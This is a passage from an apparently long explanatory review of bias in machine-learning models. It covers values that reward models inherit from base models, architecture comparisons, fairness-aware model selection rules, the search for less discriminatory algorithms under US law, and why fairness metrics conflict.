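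To measure such differences, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship). Ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, scored 263 words from this list as answers to 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

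When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

Llama-based models show a preference for agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those of a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

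A second list covers five moral concerns, and its results are less clear. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, which suggests that the models score some of these words high or low regardless of the question.

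Size might have contributed to all these differences. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues then compared the language models themselves, using versions of similar size (Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion). They measured the probabilities each model gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion list. The same pattern appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions that had only been pretrained.

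They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the largest differences. Rearranging the formula for the assistant gives

reward = (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability) + constant

so the difference in log-probability between any two language models can be read as the reward that would turn one into the other. Very rare tokens spoil this measure, because a token at one in a million in one model and one in a billion in the other has an enormous ratio that no user would ever notice. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by the average probability:

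score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A token with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 60% under Llama scores 0.63, while the rare token scores almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

Among the 85,517 tokens scored for the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size. One unusual pretraining run is very unlikely to explain such a consistent difference, even though the pretraining seed had a large effect on gender bias in the 25 copies of BERT.

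### Identical preference data

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues turned the instruction-following versions of the same two small models into reward models, using the same preference data, learning rate, batch size and two passes through the data for each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork collection, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

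On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed as Llama's scores rose for communion words such as "families" and "compromises" and Gemma's rose for agency words such as "choice". But it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

On Unified Feedback, more data reduced the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to overcome it. The source of the data mattered little. But the larger runs also made more updates to the weights, so the reduction could have come from more preferences or simply from more training. Training on the small sets for more passes would help separate the two.

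Even 100,000 preferences did not close the gap for every base model. In an exploratory test, reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favored communion even more than the Gemma-based ones did. Their gap didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and Qwen still differed from both of the others after 106,000 preferences. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 preferences, but that group had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its values.

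The researchers fixed the random seeds and report no repeat runs with other seeds. The difference went in the same direction in the ten public models and the base models, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The estimate of how much data is needed to remove the difference is much less certain, because it depends on single runs scored with one question. LoRA may also make a base model's values harder to change than full training would.

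Christian and colleagues also did not train assistants with these reward models. Their results show which single words earn the most reward, but it is still unclear how much training with these models would change an assistant's longer answers.

### A preference for familiar text

Malik and colleagues found a different kind of inheritance, in which reward models ranked text from their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. Eight language models answered 977 prompts, and the reward models ranked the answers to each prompt. The researchers compared different reward models' rankings of the same text because some of the eight language models may write better than others.

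This lean remained when the researchers separated the reward models by preference data, but models trained on preferences that included answers from a model called Tulu leaned further toward Tulu's text.

Differences in architecture can't explain all of this. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model, so they share an architecture and differ only in later training. Yet reward models based on Tulu ranked Tulu's text higher than those based on Llama did.

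Malik and colleagues also give developers a reason to take the assistant and the reward model from the same family. They trained a Tulu assistant that started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of tasks. Good reward models based on Tulu raised it to about 60, but three based on Llama Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, even though they scored higher on the reward-model benchmark. If the assistant and the reward model share a base, any value they both inherit affects the result twice, once through each model. For example, if the assistant already favors one answer over another by 2 to 1 and the reward model scores that answer one point higher, the odds become 5.4 to 1 with β at 1.

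Reward models built on very different base models share some biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which came from the same training pipeline but had different base models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer included such an expression, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

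The five models differed in how they treated length. Fein and colleagues padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer over a wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded, while several newer models did so less often. They write that the bias varies by architecture, but also note that the newer models were trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers. The curation may have overcorrected, in which case the cause would be the data rather than the architecture.

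### Swapping the instruction data

Reward models learn from preferences, while most assistants first learn from instructions paired with good answers. Itzhak and colleagues used a method they call cross-tuning to test whether the biases of instruction-trained models come from the base model or the instruction data. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and a reduced version of Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models.

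The researchers measured 32 reasoning errors. To test for one of them, anchoring, they asked a model what share of some resource to allocate, then asked again after suggesting 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The researchers could then compare models across all 32 scores to find which had similar patterns of bias.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
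|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when models are close to their own group and far from the other. Models with different base models were about 12% farther apart than models with the same one, compared with about 4% for instruction data. The base model mattered more, but a silhouette score of 0.10 means the groups overlap heavily. Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion that biases "primarily originate from pretraining" ranks the two causes correctly but suggests a clearer separation than they found.

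They also used LoRA, which may have exaggerated the base models' influence by limiting how much the instruction data could change them. But six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, with full fine-tuning on one of two instruction datasets, also grouped by base model, so LoRA is probably not the main reason for the grouping.

### Architecture or pretraining data?

None of these experiments isolates architecture, because the base models differ in pretraining data as well as design. They do show that models fine-tuned the same way can still have different biases, and that something in the base model causes the difference.

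Pretraining data alone can produce large differences in bias. *Pythia* (2023) describes an experiment that repeated part of the pretraining of several language models, changing the gendered pronouns but not the architecture or the order of the text. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favoring gender stereotypes to favoring their opposites. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that models can amplify an imbalance in how their pretraining data represent groups.

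Pre-training data also changes how model size affects bias. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared four sizes of BERT. Larger models were more toxic when pre-trained on large web scrapes, but showed stronger gender stereotypes when pre-trained on moderated sources such as Wikipedia. After fine-tuning for classification, larger models were generally less biased regardless of pre-training data.

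In an earlier study, *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) tried to separate such factors statistically. They collected 39 existing models of the BERT type, which learn by filling in missing words, and described each by 30 factors, such as its size, training text and method of splitting words into tokens. They then trained a regression model to predict two social-bias scores from these factors and concluded that size, training objective and tokenization mattered most.

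The regression was not very stable. For one of the bias scores, the factors explained 59% of the variation (R² = 0.594). Removing the number of parameters lowered this to 38%, but removing all the size-related factors, including the number of parameters, left it at 59%. This part of the analysis used only about 20 models, and many of the factors vary together. RoBERTa models, for instance, use one tokenization method and BERT models another, so an apparent effect of tokenization could come from any other difference between the two families. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that controlled training would be better, but it was too expensive.

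### Different architectures trained on the same text

A stricter comparison is to train different architectures on the same text and then test them for social bias. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) did this with ordinary "dense" transformers and mixture-of-experts models, using the same hyperparameters for both. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel versions of some layers and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have far more parameters without needing much more computation per token.

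The table pairs models with similar average accuracy on six language tasks. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped statement to an alternative, so a score of 50 means no overall preference.

| Model | Accuracy | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | CrowS-Pairs, race only | CrowS-Pairs, age only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2.7 billion parameters | 69.6% | 52.7 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
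| Mixture, 52 billion | 68.2% | 51.6 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Dense, 6.7 billion | 72.2% | 53.0 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Mixture, 207 billion | 70.7% | 52.8 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 66.7 |

The overall bias scores are close within each pair. The mixture models have lower scores for race in both pairs, by 2.3 and 7.1 points, while the difference for age changes direction between pairs. There is only one model of each size and there are no repeat runs, so the difference for race could come from the architecture or the seed.

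The paper describes the mixture models as slightly less biased than the dense ones on CrowS-Pairs, though not significantly. But its overall scores average 64.1 for the mixture models and 63.5 for the dense ones, so if anything the mixture models are slightly more biased.

An overall bias score can hide differences between categories. The dense model with 355 million parameters had an overall StereoSet score of 48.8, which looks almost neutral. But it scored 59.1 for gender and 45.7 for race, so it favored gender stereotypes and went against racial ones. The paper also warns that neither test has a clear definition of what it measures.

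On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, identical fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter dense model from 65.9% to 90.0% but lowered that of the 207-billion-parameter mixture model from 70.5% to 42.2%. The two architectures might also differ more in bias after fine-tuning, but the paper gives no bias scores for the fine-tuned models.

There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for state-space models such as Mamba. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares Mamba models with transformers at 8 billion parameters, and *Mamba-3* (2026) compares several architectures at four sizes, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same protocol. Both test language skills, not social bias. The transformer, Mamba and RWKV models that Michaelov and colleagues trained on the same text would suit a test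 of social bias, but they are small, so the test would miss any bias that appears only in larger models.

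## How should a model be chosen when candidates differ in bias?

Developers usually train many candidate models with different architectures, settings or seeds. They score each one on validation data, which are examples held out from training for this purpose, and keep the candidate with the best aggregate metric. When several candidates score nearly the same, developers using this method choose one without considering how it treats each group.

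In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times with the same architecture (DenseNet-121), pretrained weights and settings. The runs differed only in the order of the images, which the random seed determined. For every finding they examined, such as a lung mass, the 50 AUCs lay within 0.023 of one another. But the gap between men and women in true positive rate, the share of real cases that a model detects, varied by up to 22.6 percentage points between runs.

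That figure is the widest range for any finding. If the gaps follow a bell curve, 50 values typically span about 4.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 5 points even for this finding. Forde and colleagues included findings with little more than 50 test cases per sex, and one patient in a group of 50 changes the rate by two points. They also set a separate decision threshold for each model. Differences between these thresholds, which do not affect AUC, may have caused some of the variation.

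Forde and colleagues argue that the metric used to compare models can bias the choice of model. Their results show that AUC barely distinguishes models with quite different gaps, but they did not select models by several metrics and compare the outcomes.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) made that comparison in *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of ten medical image collections for which they trained over 7,000 models. For ordinary training, they trained candidates with many combinations of settings and applied three selection rules to the same candidates. Choosing by the AUC of the worst-served group gave that group better results than choosing by overall performance, with average ranks of about 1.5 and 2.5 (1 is the best of the three rules). This difference was statistically significant, but the loss in overall AUC was not.

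The ranks don't show how many points the worst-served group gained, and a test on about 20 combinations of dataset and attribute could miss a small overall loss. All the candidates were versions of ResNet-18, so this is evidence about choosing settings, not architectures.

Zong and colleagues also tested ten alternatives to ordinary training, most of them designed to reduce bias. None was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. Tan and colleagues found a similar result for many such methods in a later benchmark. A developer may therefore gain more from changing the selection rule, which takes almost no extra effort, than from adding a special training method.

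### Rules for choosing

Forde and colleagues discuss three invented models for detecting skin cancer, adapted from an earlier survey:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

When asked which model was fairest, most survey respondents chose model 1, despite its ten-point gap. The usual selection rules lead to different choices among these models.

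**Choosing by overall accuracy** selects Model 1. This rule minimizes the total number of errors and uses the most precise measurement available, since everyone in the test set contributes to it. But a small gain for the majority can cancel a large loss for a minority.

Under the **worst-group** rule, the developer picks the model whose lowest group score is highest. The lowest scores are 89%, 90% and 86%, so the developer picks model 2. Zong and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls and recommend it for diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient doesn't prevent a correct result for another. A developer can't improve a model's standing under this rule by making it worse for the other groups.

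But under the rule, a small gain for one group can justify a much larger loss for another. Moving from model 1 to model 2 raises accuracy for women by one percentage point and lowers it for men by seven. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, that means 10 fewer errors for women and 70 more for men. Forde and colleagues point out that the change might still be worthwhile if the disease were breast cancer, which is much more common in women, and model 2 missed fewer cases. Accuracy alone can't show whether it is worthwhile, because it weights missed cancers and false alarms equally.

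The worst-served group is often small, so its score is the noisiest. Even with 1,000 women in the test set, each model's accuracy for women has a standard error of about one point, as large as the difference that decides between models 1 and 2. If the gap comes mainly from noise in that group's data, no candidate can do much better for that group, and the rule chooses between models largely by chance.

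Choosing the model with the smallest gap would select Model 3, which has no gap but is less accurate than the other two for both women and men. Philosophers' leveling-down objection is that equality achieved by making people worse off may benefit nobody. Zong and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same problem in real large vision models, where equalizing performance usually meant lowering it for the better-served group, and practical methods often lowered it for both groups.

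The gap may still be worth considering when people compete for something scarce. If a hospital uses a model to allocate intensive care beds, patients in a group that the model ranks less accurately may lose beds to others. Zong and colleagues suggest prioritizing the gap in such cases. Even so, a developer with these three candidates would have no good reason to use model 3 for diagnosis.

**Pareto frontier.** A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. Models 1 and 2 are on the frontier, and model 3 is not. Limiting the choice to the frontier avoids needless losses, but the developer still needs another rule to choose between the remaining models.

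Zong and colleagues tried two selection rules. Their "minimax Pareto" rule selects the frontier model with the best worst-group score, which here is model 2. (Limiting the choice to the frontier only breaks ties, because any model that beat the winner for one group without doing worse for another would have at least as good a worst-group score.) Their other rule combines the best score achieved for each group into a hypothetical ideal, here 90% for women and 99% for men, and selects the model closest to it. Model 1 is one point away and model 2 is seven, so this rule selects model 1.

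The frontier becomes less useful as the number of groups grows. If 20 candidates have scores that are unrelated across groups, on average 3.6 of them are on the frontier with two groups and 11 with four. Real scores are usually somewhat correlated across groups, which makes the frontier smaller, but measurement noise can put a mediocre model on it.

The developer can set a floor, a minimum score that a model must reach in every group, and choose the model with the best overall score among those that meet it. With a floor of 85%, the developer chooses model 1, and with a floor of 90%, model 2. If the floor is 91%, no candidate meets it, and the developer has to find better data or a better model, or decide not to release one.

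This rule gives every group a stated minimum without sacrificing many points in one group for a tiny gain in another. The floor largely determines the outcome, so the developer should set it before seeing the results, preferably based on the accuracy the use requires. The floor also has to allow for noise. If a group has 100 people in the test set, a model needs a measured accuracy of about 86% before we can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 80%.

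For diagnosis, the easiest of these rules to defend seems to be choosing the model with the best overall score among those that meet a minimum score for every group. This holds only if the test set has enough people in each group to check that minimum. If it doesn't, switching to another rule won't help much.

### Searching among equally accurate models

A developer may not have to give up any accuracy to reduce a gap. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls it model multiplicity when models predict about equally well but differ in other ways, such as fairness. It distinguishes procedural multiplicity, in which models work differently inside, from predictive multiplicity, in which they give conflicting predictions for some people. Only predictive multiplicity can change a group gap. If a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and a linear model made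 the same prediction for each person, their gaps would be identical.

To make use of multiplicity, a developer sets a minimum accuracy, trains many models, discards those that fall short, and picks the one with the smallest disparity among the rest. Researchers call the result a less discriminatory algorithm, a name that comes from American discrimination law. Cen, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, summarize the test that courts generally use:

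1. The plaintiff shows that a practice that looks neutral has a disparate impact, meaning that outcomes differ systematically between protected groups.
2. The defendant can reply that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff then has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same goal and that the defendant could find it without undue hardship.

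In lending, housing and employment, disparate impact usually means a difference in selection rates, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. This is the demographic parity difference, not a gap in accuracy.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much retraining alone can reduce disparities. Using public data on income, employment and mortgages, they trained logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees thousands of times on different random splits of the same 3,000 records. The difference in selection rates between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points between the most and least equal models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points.

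Those are the extremes of a very large number of models, so if the disparities follow a bell curve, a 20-point range implies a standard deviation of only two or three points. Hays and colleagues also did not test neural networks, and they expect less variation with the hundreds of thousands or millions of records that lenders often have. Their results show that a search can help, but they don't establish how much it would help a bank.

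### When to stop retraining

The next model might always be better than the best so far, and critics of these searches have objected that they could go on forever. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for stopping. The firm compares the cost of training one more model with the value it places on reducing the disparity:

γ = cost of one more model / value of a one-point reduction

If another model costs $100 and the firm values a one-point reduction at $1,000, then γ is 0.1 points. The firm should continue only while it expects the next model to reduce the best disparity by more than γ. That expected gain is

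expected gain = chance that the next model is better × average improvement if it is

The firm knows neither quantity, so the method replaces each with an upper limit. A disparity can't fall below zero, so the improvement can't exceed the smallest disparity found so far, u. For the chance, Hays and colleagues prove a limit that depends only on the number of models trained, t (when t is at least 2), and the risk of error that the firm accepts, δ:

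p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The firm stops as soon as u × p is below γ. Suppose the smallest disparity stays at 10 points and δ is 5%. With γ at 1 point, the firm stops after 70 models, but with γ at 0.1 points it needs 985.

The limit, p, is cautious. If 70 models come from the same random procedure, the next one has, on average, a 1 in 71 (1.4%) chance of beating them all, yet p is almost 10%. The difference allows for an unlucky series of models and lets the firm check the result after each one without invalidating the guarantee. In the experiments, a firm using the rule generally trained tens more models than it would have with full information, and the rule performed worse for logistic regression and on the mortgage data. The true gains shrank quickly. After about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten, each additional model reduced the disparity by only hundredths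 of a percentage point on average.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gain from one more run of the same procedure is at most γ. This guarantee requires the firm to set the procedure in advance and not adjust it in response to earlier results. With a finite test set, it also assumes that the tendency to overestimate the best-scoring model does not shrink as the search continues.

The procedure does not rule out a less discriminatory model. A firm that retrains a logistic regression 1,000 times learns nothing about what a neural network or better data would achieve. The procedure can include a random choice among several architectures, in which case the guarantee covers further draws from that mixture. The guarantee also does not require a small disparity, so a firm could meet the condition and still have a large disparity.

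### What the law requires

American law has never made clear how hard firms must search for less discriminatory alternatives. Hays and colleagues note that the federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", then wrote in 2023 that some added cost would not rule out an alternative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had also called on lenders to search for such alternatives.

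The bureau has since reversed its position on disparate-impact liability. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule amending the disparate-impact provisions of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, the act does not authorize disparate-impact liability (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). That removes the bureau's basis under this act for expecting lenders to search, although the rule is being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued on October 29, 2026, according to a press release from an organization that represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

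Mortgages and rentals also come under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed rescinding its 2013 disparate-impact regulation (HUD, 2026). The act's protections would remain, but the department would leave their interpretation to the courts (Georgetown Law, *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*).

### The best of 20 models

Even a firm with good reason to search can easily overestimate what it has found. Suppose a developer trains 20 models with the same architecture and settings but different seeds. Their true gaps average 15 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and the test set measures each gap with a standard error of 4. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of

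√(3² + 4²) = 5 points

The smallest of 20 values from a bell curve is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen model will therefore appear to be about 9.3 points better than average, with a gap of only 5.7 points. But real differences between the models account for only 9/25, or 36%, of the variance in the measured gaps. The expected true advantage is

0.36 × 9.3 = 3.4 points

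The chosen model's true gap is therefore about 11.6 points, twice what the developer measured. The developer chose a better-than-average model, but nearly two thirds of the apparent improvement came from measurement error.

Training more models makes the exaggeration worse, while a larger test set reduces it:

| Models | Standard error of each gap | Apparent advantage | Expected true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
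| 20 | 4 points | 9.3 points | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 12.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 2 points | 6.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 0 | 5.6 points | 5.6 points |

Halving the standard error requires four times as many people in the test set, mostly in the smaller group. In this example, halving it improves the choice of model slightly more than training five times as many models does, and it makes the estimate much more accurate.

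The calculation treats the errors for different models as independent. If all 20 models are tested on the same people, part of the error is the same for every model. That shared part can't affect which model looks best, so the 4 points should include only the remaining error. But the shared part still makes every measured gap too high or too low by the same amount.

Measuring the chosen model again on people who played no part in training or in the choice removes the exaggeration, though it doesn't improve the choice. The chance errors in the new measurement are unrelated to those that made the model look good. In this example, the gap measured on new people would average 11.6 points. With a standard error of 4, a single measurement could still be 8 points too high or too low, so the new test set also needs enough people in the smaller group.

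Testing the chosen model on people who were set aside also works only once. A developer who dislikes the result, switches to the runner-up and tests it on the same people is now using those people to choose the model. When data are scarce, setting people aside may leave too few for making the choice well. It may then be better to compare fewer candidates than to publish a gap that is half the true one.

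### An architecture or a lucky run?

The true 3.4-point advantage of the best of the 20 models comes from its particular weights. If the developer retrains it next year on new data with a new seed, the expected gap returns to 15 points. An advantage that comes from the architecture should recur with each retraining, at least on similar data and with the same settings. If another architecture had an average gap of 12 points, a typical run of it would be nearly as good as the best of the 20, without any search.

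Choosing an architecture and choosing which trained model to release require different evidence. To choose an architecture, a developer needs the average gap over many seeds. The best run is a poor guide because it also depends on how many runs there were. An architecture with 100 runs will tend to have a better best run than an identical one with five. Dooley and colleagues therefore had reason to retrain, with new seeds, the winners of their search for fairer face-recognition networks. To choose which trained model to release, the developer needs to know how each candidate performs, and the average for its architecture matters only as background.

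The architecture with the smallest average gap doesn't always give the best single model, because variation between runs helps a developer who trains many models and keeps the best. Another architecture might have gaps that average 16 points, one point worse than in the example, but with a standard deviation of 6 across seeds instead of 3. With the same measurement error, the best of 20 runs would have an expected true gap of 6.7 points instead of 11.6. A developer who can train and test 20 models every time might reasonably prefer this architecture. Someone who trains it once would be slightly worse off on average and would have a greater risk of a very large gap.

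## What should be reported instead of a single metric?

A single accuracy figure can mislead in three ways. First, it averages over groups, so good results for a large group can hide poor ones for a small group. Reporting separate scores for each group addresses this. Second, the figure usually comes from one training run, and another seed might give a different gap between groups. Repeated runs address this chance variation, but only 11 of the 32 papers that Qian and colleagues surveyed used them. Third, accuracy is only one of many measures, and another might favor a different model. This is harder to deal with because some measures conflict, so no model can score well on all of them.

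### When measures disagree

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to quantify such disagreement using FaceNet, a network that judges whether two photographs show the same person. It gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and a pair that scores above a threshold counts as a match. Alsayed divided a public collection of faces into four groups and calculated each group's accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate (the share of true matches that the model misses). After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the groups, Alsayed compared every pair of measures:

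disagreement index = average over pairs of measures of ½ × (average difference in value + average difference in rank)

An index of 0 means perfect agreement. FaceNet scored between 1.10 and 1.14 over a range of thresholds, and ArcFace, another face recognition model, scored between 0.99 and 1.05. Alsayed concludes that a single metric is not enough to assess bias reliably.

The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The groups are not demographic, since Alsayed formed them from the first letter of each person's name, and the paper gives no intervals. The index also has a flaw, which shows up in the paper's own example of group scores:

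| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| C | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| D | 83% | 10% | 6% |

By all three measures, the model does best on group A and worst on group D. But the formula as written gives an index of 0.91 for this table, because group A has the highest accuracy and the lowest error rates, and the formula counts these opposite rankings as a conflict. If we replace accuracy with the overall error rate, the index falls to 0.02. This flaw alone can't push the index above 1.0, so FaceNet's higher values suggest some real disagreement too, though it is unclear how much. The accuracies are also inconsistent with the error rates. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, group A's accuracy would have to be between 95% and 97%.

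The student models are better evidence. On Eedi, an auditor who used only equalized odds would have missed AKT's larger ABROCA between poorer students and the rest. On OULAD, Dang and colleagues found that SAKT had the largest equalized odds difference between men and women (0.017) and the smallest ABROCA (0.015), although differences this small could come from the random seed.

### Why some measures are incompatible

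Disagreement is sometimes unavoidable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives it from a short equation that holds within any group:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group whose true label is 1. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people predicted as 1 whose true label is 1. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives.

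Suppose a model looks for a disease that is more common in group A than in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Healthy people flagged by the model | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Flagged people who have the disease | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

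The model finds the same share of cases in both groups, and 80% of the people it flags in each group have the disease, but a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group B. To equalize the false alarm rates at 20%, the model would have to flag 160 healthy people in group B. Then only half of the people flagged in group B would have the disease, compared with 80% in group A.

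This problem caused a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPVs and equal true positive rates, the equation gives black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend, which widens the difference.

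*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for models that output probabilities. It considers three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% have a true label of 1. People whose true label is 1 must have the same average score in both groups, and the same must hold for people whose true label is 0. A model can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of these is approximately true.

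The theorem applies when calibration and equal error rates are required of the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids it by requiring the scores to be calibrated and the decisions based on them to have equal error rates. But the decisions still obey Chouldechova's equation, so if base rates differ, a positive decision would be correct more often in one group than in the other.

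When architectures are tested on the same people, the base rates are the same, so this incompatibility can't explain why their gaps differ. But it does mean that switching architectures won't produce a model that looks fair on every measure, unless the new model is nearly perfect. Someone has to decide which errors matter most for the intended use, and readers need the base rates to judge that decision.

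### Groups that nobody listed

Scores by sex or age show only the failures that follow those lines. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, searched for other groups in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart, and it was right about 87% of the 22,281 test images. Their search had four steps:

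1. CLIP, which had learned from ordinary pictures and text, turned each X-ray into a list of numbers.
2. The researchers combined a compressed version of this list with the classifier's own prediction for the image.
3. A clustering program sorted the validation images into 15 groups of similar images.
4. The program assigned the test images to these groups, and the researchers measured the classifier's performance in each.

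They compared the results with those for 17 groups defined by the records, such as women, people over 60 and X-rays taken from the front:

| Measure | Groups from the records | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| True positive rate | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

To guard against false discoveries, the researchers formed the groups on one set of images and measured performance on another, so a group of images that the classifier got wrong by chance would not keep its low score. They also corrected for the number of comparisons with the Bonferroni method, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. After this correction, accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images.

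As a further check, the researchers added two marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in images with the disease. The program had no information about the marks, but it separated the images by whether they had both marks, only the tag, only the lines, or neither.

These precautions don't address a problem in the clustering itself. The program sorts images partly by the classifier's predictions, so it can group images with high predicted probabilities together. Such a group will have high true and false positive rates even if its images have nothing else in common. In the group with 61% accuracy, for example, the classifier predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image, and 61% of the images showed one. Without this group, the discovered groups' accuracies range from 76% to 92%, hardly wider than the range for the groups from the records.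 It was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from the rest, and this may also result from the clustering, since selecting images with similar scores tends to lower the AUC.

The search was still useful, because the group with the second-lowest accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, which the original records did not list. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the disease) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. There were only 200 of these images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

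The groups also depend on the network used to describe the images. With a version of CLIP trained on biomedical data, the range of accuracies was similar, but four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. A report should therefore name the search method and treat the groups as leads to investigate. To compare architectures, it would be better to leave the classifiers' predictions out of the clustering, so that every architecture is scored on the same groups. However, the search might then miss a feature that affects one classifier's predictions but hardly changes the image's general appearance.

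### A fuller report

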